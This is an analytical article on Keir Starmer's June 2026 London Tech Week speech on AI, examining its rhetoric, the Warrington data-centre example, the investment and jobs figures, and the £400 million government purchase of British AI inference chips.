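# Keir Starmer's London Tech Week 2026 speech and how it framed AI for Britain

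## The speech of 8 June 2026 and its setting

On Monday 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister and Labour leader, opened London Tech Week, an annual technology conference, with a speech about what Britain should do with artificial intelligence (AI). He said that the country could lead a technological revolution and that his government would make sure working people shared in the gains. He also announced that the government would buy about £400 million worth of specialist AI chips. On 22 June he announced that he would resign, in a statement that LabourList published as *Read Keir Starmer's resignation speech in full* (2026).

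The conference, the thirteenth London Tech Week, took place at Olympia, an exhibition centre in west London. According to BusinessCloud (2026), it brought together technology and political leaders, scientists and investors from 130 countries. Starmer spoke to them as people he already knew. He had also opened the previous year's conference, with a speech the government published as *Prime Minister’s remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, and he told the audience that their complaints about doing business in Britain had shaped his policy.

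That policy rested on the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which made 50 recommendations for building up Britain's AI industry and putting the technology to use. Much of the plan concerns compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems, which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. To attract data centres, the government designates AI Growth Zones, which have faster grid connections and lower energy bills. Startups Magazine's *AI is helping British startups to shine* (2026) reported that companies had promised £28.2 billion of private investment across five such zones. Liz Kendall led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy, when Starmer spoke.

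### Starmer's position in June 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 by a wide margin, but in the local elections of 7 May 2026 it lost more seats than any other party. *Local Elections 2026* (Eichler, 2026) reports that Labour lost 1,496 councillors and 38 councils, while Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party, gained 1,451 councillors. *Keir Starmer's party lost big in U.K. local elections* (Duster, 2026) gives a lower figure of more than 1,100 seats lost, and reports that Labour's vote also collapsed in Wales, its heartland for decades. Labour MPs began calling on Starmer to go, and he replied that he was "not going to walk away".

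When the health secretary, Wes Streeting, resigned, PBS reported that more than 81 of Labour's 403 members of the House of Commons had publicly told Starmer to quit. A challenger for the party leadership needs the backing of 81. The most likely successor was Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester. He needed a seat in parliament to stand for the leadership, and was contesting a by-election in Makerfield, in north-west England, on 18 June. If he won, he was "almost certain to challenge" Starmer, according to an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, *Starmer’s future on the line as Britain holds closely watched vote* (2026).

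The technology speech fell ten days before a vote that could end Starmer's premiership. UKPOL's *Starmer to Say Technology Revolution Must Work for Everyone*, a preview published that day, suggested that Downing Street hoped to turn attention from party quarrels back to policy. But two days later, a left-wing daily used a photograph of the speech to illustrate *Starmer planning to fight Burnham challenge* (Morning Star, 2026), an article about his struggle to keep his job.

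On 11 May, in *Prime Minister and Leader of the Labour Party Keir Starmer’s speech*, Starmer admitted that he had talked too much about what he was doing for working people and too little about "why or who I stand for". "Stories beat spreadsheets," he added. The speech at Olympia reads like an attempt to follow his own advice.

### From Warrington to the "precipice"

Starmer (2026) opened *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* with the story of Warrington, a town in north-west England where a Unilever factory had made soap for more than 130 years and then closed. He said the site was now becoming an AI data centre, with new investment and skilled jobs. He said Lanarkshire, Liverpool and Leeds had similar stories, and called them glimpses of "an emerging revolution in technology" that Britain was uniquely placed to lead.

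Starmer then turned to the technology sector as a whole. He said that Britain had the third largest technology economy in the world and that its start-ups had raised close to half of all European technology investment so far that year. He credited his government with some of this and listed four things that companies need: freedom to move fast, talent, capital and customers. He matched each with a policy, such as simpler regulation for freedom to move fast, and trade deals and public procurement for customers. He then repeated the two figures, added Britain's "pipeline of talent", and said that the country had every reason to be confident. The headlines came from his next sentence: "We are on the precipice of something truly extraordinary."

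Up to that point he had mentioned AI only once, as the future business of the Warrington site. The sentence ends a passage about start-up funding, trade deals and pension money. Starmer then went straight on to "a bigger question", which was what kind of country Britain wanted to be as the revolution unfolded. He turned to AI by name about ten short lines after that.

Press reports tied Starmer's precipice remark to AI more directly than he did. The headline of TechRadar's *‘Innovation is in this country's DNA’* (2026) had him saying that the country was on the precipice of something extraordinary "when it comes to AI", but the outlet added those last words. GMX (2026) also presented the line as a comment on AI, and placed it directly after his remark about a revolution that Britain could lead, although in the speech the whole passage on investment and regulation separates the two. The reports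 compressed the speech more than they invented a meaning, since his one example of the revolution was an AI data centre and he was plainly heading towards AI. Still, the line's place in the speech does not support quoting it as his forecast of what AI will do, because he was talking about how well British technology was doing.

"Precipice" is an odd word here because it usually implies a coming fall, and nothing around Starmer's sentence suggests that he meant a warning. Kendall, speaking the same day, used the more common phrase "on the cusp of great change".

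### The three options

Starmer took it as given that the revolution was coming and would transform the economy. For him, the open question was "whether we shape this change" or let it shape Britain. He said the country had three options on AI.

1. It could stick its head in the sand, pretend that nothing was happening and hope for the best.
2. It could "remove the guardrails completely" and ignore the consequences, among which he listed communities left behind, wealth and power in fewer hands, and a more dangerous internet for children.
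3. It could take "a third path", on which government backs British technology companies, helps them to start, grow and stay in the country, and sees that communities everywhere feel the rewards.

He said he would not accept either of the first two. He described the third at greater length, saying government would support risk-takers, make "its own bets", keep Britain "sovereign", and give working people security through the change.

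This is an argument by elimination, and it works only if the list is complete and somebody holds the rejected positions. Starmer did not say who holds them. Kendall came closer to identifying opponents. *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026), delivered the same day, rejected the idea that Britain should "pause AI", arguing that others would then exploit the technology according to their own interests and values. A day later, *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* accused "other political parties and politicians", also without naming them, of wanting to retreat from progress. But people who want to pause AI think it is happening too fast, so they are hardly pretending that it isn't happening, which was Starmer's first option. The opponents Kendall had in mind do not fit his other two options either.

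The second option has the same problem because of the word "completely". A politician who wants fewer rules for AI can agree with Starmer that abolishing all of them would be reckless. Minutes earlier, Starmer had listed simpler regulation among his achievements, so he too wanted fewer rules in some areas. The closest thing to a real target appears in Kendall's speech at the summit, where she said that governments of the 1980s and 1990s had left workers to cope with industrial change on their own.

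Starmer's third path rules out leaving the AI industry to the market, a commitment that many free-market politicians would reject. The chip purchase he announced a few minutes later was an example of this commitment. The third path also rules out any attempt to slow AI down, though Starmer never argued against one. He took the pace as given, and near the end he said that it "will not slow down".

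Starmer's third path does little to settle Labour's argument over regulation. Two days after the speech, Bamber (2026) wrote in *On 'big tech' good regulation helps good growth* that Labour did not need to choose between growth and regulation, only to decide what kind of growth it wanted. Both Bamber, who argued for regulating large technology companies, and a Labour colleague who wanted lighter rules could have endorsed the third path, because Starmer did not say which guardrails he would keep or how strong they should be. His list of dangers also left out the loss of human control over AI, which Burnham, as prime minister, warned of six months later, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

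### From the three tasks to the closing choices

Starmer set government three tasks. The first was to give innovators the tools to keep their ideas in Britain, and he pointed to record funding for research and development. The second was to create the conditions for companies to grow. As evidence that foreign firms were following the government's lead, he named two American ones: Reflection AI, which he said would create a thousand roles in Britain over three years, and the chip designer AMD. The third was to act as a partner to innovators as well as their regulator, above all by buying what they make.

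The chip purchase belonged to this third task. Starmer presented it as part of a new strategy for "sovereign compute", the government's term for computing capacity over which Britain has some control, and said it offered a "generational opportunity" to promising start-ups. The government would also expand an existing testbed for AI computing systems into a national facility.

Starmer's tone then changed. "But I know there are worries too," he said, adding that people had to see benefits in their own communities "for any of it to carry consent". This made public approval a condition of everything he had described. He spoke of workers afraid for their jobs, parents afraid for their children, and people outside London who suspected that AI was for richer people far away. He was at his most candid here, conceding that the confidence of his opening was not widely shared, and this gave the promises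 that followed a political purpose.

Child safety came first among them. Starmer recalled that earlier in the year people had used Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to make explicit images, and that the government "took them on". He then called on technology companies to build controls into devices to stop children from sending or receiving sexually explicit images, and threatened to change the law if they did not.

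Starmer said 1.7 million workers had received AI training, towards the target he had set a year earlier of 7.5 million by 2030. He did not claim to know where AI would disrupt work. He offered those it might affect wider policies, including more apprenticeships and a Youth Guarantee, as "our answer to a changing economy".

He cited faster NHS diagnoses, smaller court backlogs and quicker planning decisions as benefits of AI that people could already feel in public services. He also said that AI tutors would go to the 450,000 children on free school meals, and that a new AI jobs tool would help unemployed people find vacancies and write CVs.

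Then he returned to Warrington and closed with a list of choices. Britain could have a young person ready for the future or one struggling to find a place in it, a community that watches opportunity pass by or one that new investment revives, a country that watches the future unfold or one that helps to build it. As with the three options, nobody would defend the worse half of any pair, so the pairs express an aspiration without saying what it would cost or who would lose by it. He followed them with four sentences beginning "we choose", the last of them a promise of "a stronger, fairer Britain".

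### Who announced what

Ministers, companies and the mayor of London all made announcements around the time of the speech, and some accounts have credited Starmer with some that others made. The table shows the announcements that came from the government.

| Speaker | Occasion | Main announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Keir Starmer | London Tech Week, 8 June | About £400 million for AI chips; a larger national testbed for AI computing; the call for device controls to protect children; the AI jobs tool |
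| Liz Kendall | AI Adoption Summit at the Science Museum, 8 June | More than £200 million to help businesses adopt AI; a £20 million alliance of unions and employers on entry-level jobs; summer AI bootcamps for school leavers |
| Liz Kendall | London Tech Week, 9 June | The contents of the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which DSIT had published the day before, including a £750 million supercomputer |

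The organisers' summary on the website of London Tech Week (2026) lists the £750 million supercomputer among Starmer's announcements, but he did not mention it in the published text. Kendall described it the next day and said that over half of its funding would go to inference chips, which run AI models after training. She then listed the £400 million of chip purchases, but did not say explicitly whether that money was part of the £750 million. Electronic Specifier's *Prime Minister Sir Keir Starmer talks AI at LTW 2026* (2026) likewise attributed to Starmer the announcement that AMD would invest £2 billion in Britain over five years, but in the transcript he says only that the company was "doubling down on Britain". City AM's *Starmer: Britain must ‘not stick its head in the sand’ on AI* attributed the jobs alliance to Kendall.

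The business secretary, Peter Kyle, had told the *Sunday Times* that the state would take bigger stakes in fast-growing British firms, according to The Independent's *Starmer to unveil artificial intelligence plan to help jobseekers find work* (2026). Kyle's statement went further than anything Starmer said in the speech about making bets.

### The missing words

The government's website describes its transcript of the speech as "exactly as it was delivered", but officials cut it in four places and marked each cut "political content redacted". Civil servants run the site and must stay impartial between parties, so they remove party-political remarks.

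The first cut comes straight after "third path", where Starmer gave his policy a name or an owner. Electronic Specifier reported that he called it the "Labour approach". That wording relies on one reporter's hearing, in an article that also misnames Reflection AI as Inflection AI, and City AM printed only a dash in place of the words. But the phrase fits with Starmer's speech of 11 May, in which he repeatedly ended passages with "the Labour choice".

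Two of the other cuts fall between "this" and "Government", where the missing word is almost certainly "Labour". The officials were not consistent, as the transcript of Kendall's speech the next day still includes "a Labour Government".

The remaining cut is harder to reconstruct. It follows the passage about people who think that technology is for "somebody already ahead", and the text resumes with "Because", so Starmer had presumably just spoken about whose side Labour was on. City AM, TechRadar and Electronic Specifier do not report the missing words. Before the speech, The Independent quoted him saying that the technology revolution must work for everyone, "not just a privileged few". Those words are not in the published text, and it is unclear whether he dropped them or said them in the missing passage.

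The cuts make the speech look less partisan than it was. The official version describes a third path between two extremes without linking it to a party, but if Electronic Specifier's account is accurate, Starmer presented that path at Olympia as Labour's answer. Defending his leadership on 11 May, he had said that he knew "whose side I am on", spoken of a country "taking control of its future", and promised a "stronger, fairer Britain". He repeated all three phrases on 8 June with little or no change.

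## Growth: the Warrington factory and the investment figures

To make his case for growth, Starmer used Warrington as his example of a town that AI was reviving and cited investment figures as proof that British technology was already doing well. Both claims are partly true, but in each he described plans as though they were results.

### The site at Bank Quay

The factory did close, although by then it made washing powder rather than soap. In 2020 Unilever proposed to shut it and move most of its Persil and Surf powder production to a manufacturing partner elsewhere in Europe. Shoppers were switching to liquids and capsules, the market for powder had shrunk by 15% in four years, and the plant was running at less than half its capacity. It employed 123 people and stopped production that October.

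The seven-acre site, near Warrington Bank Quay railway station, went on the market in 2021. Place North West's *Former Unilever factory to become data centre* identifies the buyer as Dante FS Group, a Warrington company that began in fire and security systems and had a turnover of £13.4 million in the year to March 2024. Dante plans a data centre of up to 260,000 square feet called Platform @Bank Quay. Its subsidiary Platform Data Centres UK, formed in September 2025, will develop it.

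*Historic Warrington soap factory to become cutting edge AI data centre* (Downtown in Business, 13 November 2025) reported that contractors had begun demolition and that Dante aimed to submit a detailed planning application before Christmas. Dante planned to draw power from several sources, perhaps including hydrogen from HyNet, a hydrogen scheme in north-west England. It hoped to serve large cloud companies and research institutions but named no tenant, and the launch coverage gave neither a cost nor a source of funds. Place North West put the first data centre of a council scheme in Blackpool at £60 million, more than four times Dante's yearly turnover, so Dante would almost certainly need outside money.

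Little seems to have changed by the time Starmer spoke. The 18-month demolition programme should have been less than halfway through on 8 June 2026, and should still have some months to run in December 2026. Data Center Map's online directory entry, *Platform @Bank Quay*, still listed the project as "Planned" in August 2026, with no capacity or opening date. Local and trade coverage contains no sign that Dante has submitted its planning application, secured a grid connection, raised the money or signed a tenant. It may have done some of this quietly, but developers usually publicise a tenant or a power supply, because each helps to attract the other. Power could be the hardest part, because Warrington lies outside the five AI Growth Zones and the project cannot count on their faster grid connections.

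Starmer said the factory "is being transformed" into a new AI data centre. The present tense is just about accurate, because demolition crews were on the site. But the demolition was approved in 2024, before Platform existed, as a way of making the land easier to sell, so it is weak evidence for the data centre. Starmer went on to say that the project was "bringing in new investment" and "new skilled jobs", which is harder to defend. The developers had promised high-tech jobs for the town, but Warrington-Worldwide's *Former Unilever factory site set to be reborn as major Data Centre*, the fullest local report, gives no number. Little more could safely be said than that a local company owned the site, was clearing it and hoped to build on it.

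The claim became stronger as other people repeated it. Microsoft's *London Tech Week 2026* (2026), the company's account of the opening day, said the factory "has been transformed into an AI datacentre".

Ministers had known of the project since the autumn of 2025, when the local MP, Sarah Hall, raised it in the House of Commons. According to Warrington-Worldwide's *MP backs Warrington’s AI data centre future on former Unilever site*, the secretary of state called such developments "bold, future-facing investment". Carl Oates, a director of Dante, recalled in the same article that "generations of families" had worked at the plant. Starmer spoke of generations of local people and families who built their lives around the factory, which sounds a good deal like the developer's publicity.

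### How many people a data centre employs

Even if Dante builds everything it has planned, the projects may create few jobs for their cost. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a House of Commons Library research briefing for MPs dated 23 November, describes the number of jobs data centres create as "relatively modest" for their size and cost, because they are highly automated. Its example is a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, with room for up to ten data centres. The developers expect it to create 400 permanent full-time jobs on site, or one job for every £25 million invested and about 40 for each building.

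The University of Bath's *The economic pros and cons of building more and more data centres* (2025) gives a similar estimate of around 20 staff for many data centres. Based on these figures, Warrington might get between 20 and just over 100 permanent jobs. A large, busy site could be near the top of that range, but it would probably still employ fewer people than the washing-powder plant did in its last year.

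Only about one in ten of the 4,000 jobs that the government said in September 2024 the Blyth campus would create would be permanent jobs at the site. Asked for the evidence four months later, the minister Chris Bryant cited the county council's expectations of more than 1,600 direct jobs, 1,200 of them in construction, and over 2,700 indirect and induced jobs (Bryant, 2025, *Data Centres*). Indirect jobs are at suppliers, and induced jobs exist because workers spend their wages.

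The local Labour MP, Ian Lavery, thought even that too high. He told BBC News that, according to the Commons Library, a big data centre might employ about 150 people once it was running (*Questions over AI centre's 4,000 jobs claim*). All of these numbers are still forecasts, since the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* gives 2028 as the opening date.

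Supporters of data centres say that counting only the people who work in them misses most of the benefit. The industry's trade body, techUK, estimates that if Britain's capacity grew by 15% a year instead of 10%, then between 2025 and 2035 the economy would gain an extra £44 billion of output, 40,200 jobs running data centres, 18,200 jobs building them and £9.7 billion in tax. It also estimates that each operating job supports between 1.4 and 2.5 others in the wider economy.

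The job estimates rest on very little evidence. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2025), in *Data centres*, an earlier edition of the Commons Library briefing, explain that techUK assumed 54 staff per site, the midpoint between two industry figures. Multiplying 54 by Britain's estimated 450 data centres gives 24,300, exactly techUK's figure for direct jobs today. According to techUK's technical annex, the lower figure, 20, came from a member of an industry council who assumed three or four people per shift plus some administrators. The higher figure, 88, came from a study of a single operator, Equinix. With the lower figure, the whole sector would employ 9,000 people directly, and with the higher one almost 40,000.

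The government's argument relies less on jobs. Answering for ministers in the House of Lords in April, Lloyd (2026, *Data Centres*) said that data centres support digital services which raise productivity across the economy, from finance to the public sector. That is a good reason for a country to want data centres but a weaker one for a particular town, because a bank in London can use a computer in Warrington without spending anything there. Some firms do like to be near data centres, and a consultancy made that case for a proposed site in east London, but its example was London's existing cluster of digital companies, which Warrington does not have.

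The area itself gains mainly construction work, contracts for local suppliers and business rates, the tax on commercial property. Figures for all three are available for Lanarkshire, which Starmer mentioned alongside Warrington. DataVita, a Scottish operator, has run a data centre at Chapelhall for more than ten years, is building another beside it and has applied for permission to add a third. *DataVita seeks approval for third Chapelhall data centre* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the third would cost £849.6 million to build and provide 120 permanent jobs. DataVita expects to place at least 40% of the capital contracts with local suppliers and to pay the council more than £30 million in business rates over 25 years, or about £1.2 million a year. It has also set aside £75 million over 15 years for a community fund, which no tax law requires. At £5 million a year, the fund would be worth about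 four times as much locally as the rates. In October 2026 the government published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant to encourage developers to offer benefits of this kind.

The Lanarkshire project is much further along than Warrington, with lenders, a tenant and a building site. The Scottish National Investment Bank, one of the lenders, describes a debt facility of about £300 million to expand the existing centre and build another next to it. The American company CoreWeave has leased all the capacity for 15 years. The bank expects around 600 construction jobs and about 100 permanent ones. These figures are far below the £8.2 billion and 3,400 jobs that the government forecasts for the whole growth zone.

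The weak point is electricity. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* summarises an investigation by *The Guardian*, which obtained internal correspondence about the wider complex. The government had promised that on-site renewables would supply all its power, while officials and developers privately acknowledged an "issue" with "power provision". The government now says the complex will connect to the national grid and that renewables will "overwhelmingly" meet its needs. Even so, Starmer could have accurately described what was happening in Lanarkshire in the present tense, although it did not involve a closed soap factory.

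### "Third largest" and "close to half"

Starmer called Britain the third largest technology economy in the world but did not say what measure he was using. Countries can be ranked by their technology companies' output, by how many people those companies employ or by what investors think they are worth, and the rankings could differ. British governments have tended to use investors' valuations. In 2022 ministers celebrated Britain as the third country, after the United States and China, to have a technology sector worth $1 trillion. *Starmer opens London Tech Week with AI investment push* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a new valuation of £1.2 trillion from Tech Nation, an organisation that supports and studies British technology firms. Starmer's ranking is probably based on the same kind of figure, in which case it reflects the value of companies and is a poor guide to wages or jobs.

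Bacudo also traces the claim about European investment to Tech Nation, which put the venture funding of British AI start-ups for the first half of 2026 at over £8.2 billion. The report appeared on 9 June, so the "first half" was at most a little over five months. The £8.2 billion also covers only AI companies, whereas Starmer spoke of all technology. Checking his claim would require the totals for all British start-ups and for Europe, and Bacudo's article gives neither.

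Starmer first said British start-ups had raised "close to half" of European technology investment, then a moment later rounded this up to "half of all European tech investment". He also called each investment an endorsement of his government's approach. Investors were buying stakes in particular companies, though they may well have liked the approach too. Britain's share of European tech investment can also rise simply because investors put less into France or Germany.

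Venture funding is usually uneven over a few months, so a few large deals could account for much of the total, though Tech Nation's headline figure does not show how much. PhysicsX, a London company that uses AI for engineering design, announced a $300 million round around the time of the conference, and about three dozen rounds of that size would make up £8.2 billion. Most British start-ups could therefore have found it hard to raise any money even in a record half-year for AI funding.

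### The company pledges

On 12 June, as the conference ended, the government put the week's new investment at more than £6 billion and the new jobs at around 8,000. It itemised them in *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment*. The table shows the largest entries, along with Reflection AI, whose thousand roles Starmer cited in the speech.

| Company | Investment | Jobs | Timetable |
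|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, chip designer | Up to £2 billion | None stated | Five years |
| Nebius, AI cloud company | About £1.7 billion | None stated | 65 megawatts of capacity by 2027 |
| Amazon | More than £1 billion | Up to 4,000 | None stated; one of two warehouses already open |
| Ark, data-centre operator | £807 million | None stated | None stated |
| Eros Innovation, film and AI company | £265 million | More than 3,000 across 15 productions | Five years |
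| Reflection AI, American AI developer | None stated | More than 1,000 | Over 100 within a year, the rest within three |

The money and the jobs come from different companies. AMD, Nebius and Ark account for about £4.5 billion, more than two-thirds of the money, but the government gave no job figures for any of them. Amazon and Eros account for some 7,000 jobs, more than four-fifths of the total in the list. The Amazon jobs are at warehouses in Northamptonshire, and the Eros jobs are spread over 15 productions, including films. The government counted these warehouse and production jobs in a total it presented as evidence of Britain's "AI leadership". The other companies account for fewer than 1,500 jobs, most of them from Reflection AI's plans.

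The total is also generous. The sums the government gave in pounds add up to about £6.3 billion, and they exceed £6 billion only if AMD spends close to its maximum. Amazon's billion is part of a £40 billion programme that the company had already planned. Up to £150 million is public money, which the state-owned British Business Bank is putting into a fund for hardware companies. Ark's expansion will house some of Nebius's equipment, so the two entries partly cover the same computing capacity, though the government didn't necessarily count any money twice.

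AMD's pledge is the broadest of the three that ministers promoted most. According to Bacudo, it covers computing infrastructure with the University of Cambridge, research with Imperial College and direct investment in British start-ups. Nebius's pledge is more specific and consists of three installations of chips from the American company Nvidia. Reflection AI's is mostly a forecast of its own growth. It planned to hire more than 100 people in the first 12 months, leaving about nine-tenths of the hiring for later, when the young company's prospects could be very different.

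The government mentioned no contract that would oblige Reflection AI, Nebius or AMD to spend the money or hire the people. Nebius may have signed orders for equipment, but those would bind it to its suppliers rather than to Britain. Some smaller items on the list were closer to completion. Amazon had opened its Northampton warehouse, and Oxford Quantum Circuits, a British quantum-computing company, had secured £260 million from investors. It is too early to judge delivery on the three big pledges, because Reflection AI's first hundred hires are due by June 2027, Nebius's capacity is due by the end of that year, and AMD has until 2031.

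Earlier announcements give some reason for caution. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* reported that Microsoft, the planned anchor tenant, withdrew in October 2026 from a delayed data centre that the British company Nscale was developing at Loughton in Essex. The law firm CMS notes another finding by *The Guardian*, that £20 billion of a "potential" £30 billion investment by OpenAI in North Tyneside was "totally hypothetical". Neither case involves AMD, Nebius or Reflection AI, but both suggest treating a pledge made in conference week as a statement of intent, not as growth, until there is a lease, a grid connection or a payroll.

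### Start-ups that stay small

Adam French, a partner at the venture capital firm Antler, complained that politicians and industry leaders at London Tech Week had celebrated funding figures and AI infrastructure while neglecting what stops start-ups from becoming global companies (Koopman, 2026, *London Tech Week was 'complacency in conference form'*). He said Britain had spent ten years lamenting the sale of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, instead of working out how to build the next one.

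The speech gives his point some support. Starmer wanted British companies to grow at home, but his two examples of growth, Reflection AI and AMD, were American. PhysicsX and Oxford Quantum Circuits would have suited his argument better, and both were on the government's list four days later.

French's statistic is less convincing than his complaint. Antler studied more than 40,000 British funding rounds and found that only about 12% of start-ups get from seed funding, the first money from outside investors, to a Series A, the first large round. Koopman's report has no equivalent figure for the United States or France, so it is hard to tell whether 12% is low. Many start-ups also fail to raise more because their product does not sell, and investors are right to turn them down. French has an interest here too, since Antler backs companies at the earliest stages and gains when other investors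 fund the next stage.

The government's main answer is pension money. Starmer said it was "unlocking more investment from pension funds and insurers", and Kendall promised reforms that week to steer more pension capital into growing British companies. The British Business Bank's £150 million, its largest ever investment in a fund, is meant to help hardware companies scale up, though the fund's managers are Silicon Valley investors. These measures could help a company that already has customers and needs tens of millions of pounds to expand. They would do less for the 88% in Antler's figures, because pension funds rarely back a business that has only just spent its seed money.

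Procurement, the other part of the answer, could help companies earlier. A public contract gives a young firm income without requiring it to give up shares, and gives private investors some evidence that its product works. Starmer promised innovators "the best chance to compete for public contracts", but they would still have to win those contracts against larger suppliers. He went further for companies that design AI chips, offering to buy what they make.

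## The £400 million purchase of AI chips

The £400 million chip purchase was the main new commitment in Starmer's speech. By December 2026 three British start-ups had won contracts for the first £146.8 million. The government had shown no sign of starting to buy the rest, and it had not announced where it would put the supercomputer that the chips are for.

### Where the £400 million sits

DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) includes the £400 million in its £750 million budget for a new supercomputer, which is about two-thirds of the plan's £1.1 billion. The £400 million is therefore part of the £1.1 billion, although Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) makes them sound like separate sums by saying the plan "builds on" Starmer's £400 million.

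| Part of the plan | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | £750 million | A mixed-chip machine for public research, including £400 million of specialised chips |
| Innovation | £120 million | Grants and prototyping for chip companies, including at least £20 million for a testing laboratory |
| Skills | £80 million | Bursaries, doctoral training and work in schools |
| British Business Bank | Up to £150 million | A stake in a venture fund for hardware companies |

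The supercomputer will join the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of publicly funded AI machines that researchers, start-ups and public bodies can use free of charge. It will combine several kinds of chip, each suited to different work, with software to coordinate them. The government plans to buy another £750 million supercomputer for the University of Edinburgh to run climate models and other simulations. The two are easy to confuse, which is probably why Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, puts the AIRR machine in Edinburgh.

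Starmer called the £400 million a "major new commitment", but ministers had promised up to a quarter of it the previous November. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), told a House of Lords committee that the government would commit up to £100 million to buying chips from British AI hardware companies. The June plan raised this to £150 million and added a second purchase of £250 million.

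The £80 million for skills also included old money; £45 million of it was new, according to the UK government's press release for the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*. DSIT expects the semiconductor industry to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030. The plan pays for 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three years and supports 500 more PhD students. These students would fill about a sixth of the gap even if all of them joined the industry and none would have done so anyway.

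### How the government promises to buy a chip that doesn't exist

The £150 million is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, a news report on the original £100 million commitment, says ministers modelled it on Britain's purchases of Covid vaccines.

1. The government sets a specification. In June it said that the hardware would have to outperform the best then available.
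2. It promises to buy hardware that meets the specification, up to a fixed sum. In this case it ran a procurement and signed contracts with the companies it chose.
3. The companies finish developing their chips, largely with investors' money, which is easier to raise once they have a customer.
4. The companies show that their hardware meets the specification.
5. The government buys the hardware and installs it in AIRR, where researchers use it for real work.

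The purchase removes the risk that a start-up builds a good chip and nobody buys it. That risk is serious because a chip company spends years and a lot of money before its first sale, and data centre operators have good reason to stay with suppliers whose products they already know. A signed contract gives the start-up some income to show investors. Once its chips are running in AIRR, it also has a working installation to show other customers.

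The start-up still carries the technical risk. Narayan's letter made the original £100 million subject to due diligence and to companies reaching a performance benchmark. If the later contracts keep that condition, a company whose chip falls short will get nothing. The standard could also rise, because Nvidia and other large suppliers will keep improving their products while the start-ups finish theirs.

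The contracts won't pay for much of the development either. Three companies are sharing £146.8 million, an average of just under £49 million each, while Fractile, one of the three, raised £165 million from investors in one round in May 2026. The companies stand to gain more from the customers that follow the government. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* reports that Fractile was in talks with Anthropic, the American AI company, and a contract with a company that size could be worth far more than Fractile's share of the government's money.

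### Why inference chips

The £150 million is only for inference chips, which run AI models that have already been trained. Most AI computing today uses graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose chips that can both train and run models. A few large companies dominate the GPU market, and a British start-up would have little hope of displacing them. But running a model is a narrower job than training one, so a designer can leave out some of what a GPU needs and try to make the chip faster or use less electricity.

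DSIT argues that the market is moving from general-purpose chips towards ones built for particular tasks, and that this gives newcomers an opening. The shift also suits Britain, which has chip designers and university research in photonics, the use of light to carry or process information. Lumai, a University of Oxford spin-out, is developing processors that do AI calculations with light instead of electrons. Every use of an AI tool requires inference, so demand for inference chips should grow as more people use AI, and cheaper inference would benefit almost everyone in the industry.

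The same reasoning has attracted many competitors, some of them much richer. According to a headline carried by EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026), Cerebras, an American company that sells inference chips, raised more than $5.5 billion when it went public in May, which is about ten times the £400 million.

### The testbed

The testbed that Starmer promised to expand is the Scaling Inference Lab, near Cambridge, where companies can build their hardware into full systems and run real AI workloads on them. ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, set up the lab with £50 million, and the non-profit CommonAI runs it. The plan added at least £20 million.

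The lab fits between the third and fourth steps of the advance market commitment. A chip that looks fast in a designer's simulation may perform worse when it has to work with memory, networking and software from other suppliers. Finding this out in a laboratory is much cheaper than finding it out in a national supercomputer. Good lab results could also persuade private customers, who have little reason to trust a start-up's own figures.

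One such figure comes from Oriole Networks, a London company working with AMD through the lab on a network that moves data between chips as light. According to Blackman, Oriole claims its system cuts GPU idle time from a typical 60% to less than 1%. Data-centre operators would be interested if the lab confirmed even half of that improvement.

In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) said the lab was already running real workloads on British hardware, though it gave no results. It announced that the extra funding would rise to £25 million and that £9.8 million would go to the AIRR Foundry, a smaller supercomputer at Durham University where companies can demonstrate their hardware to possible customers.

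In the same passage of the speech, Starmer mentioned a "multi-billion pound infrastructure programme" that would support start-ups. This was probably the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, through which the government will buy cloud computing. According to the plan, the programme will provide "opportunities" for British hardware companies, but it sets aside no share for them. Even a small share of a programme that size could matter more to them than the £400 million.

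### Who won the first contracts

DSIT said in June that it would award the £150 million "this summer", and repeated this at the end of July. The award came on 6 December, under a new prime minister. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade named the winners in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) as Fractile, Lumai and OLIX, a chip company founded in 2024. All three are British, so the work still went to British designers despite the delay.

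EconoTimes pointed out that the contracts came to £3.2 million less than the budget, with no explanation, and that ministers did not disclose each company's share or a delivery timetable. The missing split matters more than the small gap, because without it outsiders cannot tell whether the government divided the money evenly or put most of it into one design.

Ministers said the purchase would create more than 450 jobs, or one for about every £326,000 of contracts. That is far more jobs per pound than at the Blyth data-centre campus, though private investors will also pay for many of them.

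The state has also invested in two of the winners. Its £500 million venture fund, Sovereign AI, put money into OLIX in a funding round announced in August, and into Fractile in November, alongside the British Business Bank. Starmer had said that government should make "its own bets", and backing a company with both capital and orders makes some sense. But the government must now judge how well hardware performs when it partly owns the companies that make it, and a failed test would reduce the value of its shares. Private customers may discount its verdict unless somebody independent runs the tests and publishes the results.

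Two days after the award, the Cabinet Office said the government had "delivered" more than £300 million of investment under the plan. "Committed" would have been more accurate, because the chip contracts appear to make up nearly half of that sum and the hardware they cover is not due to start running in AIRR until early 2028.

### A supercomputer without a site

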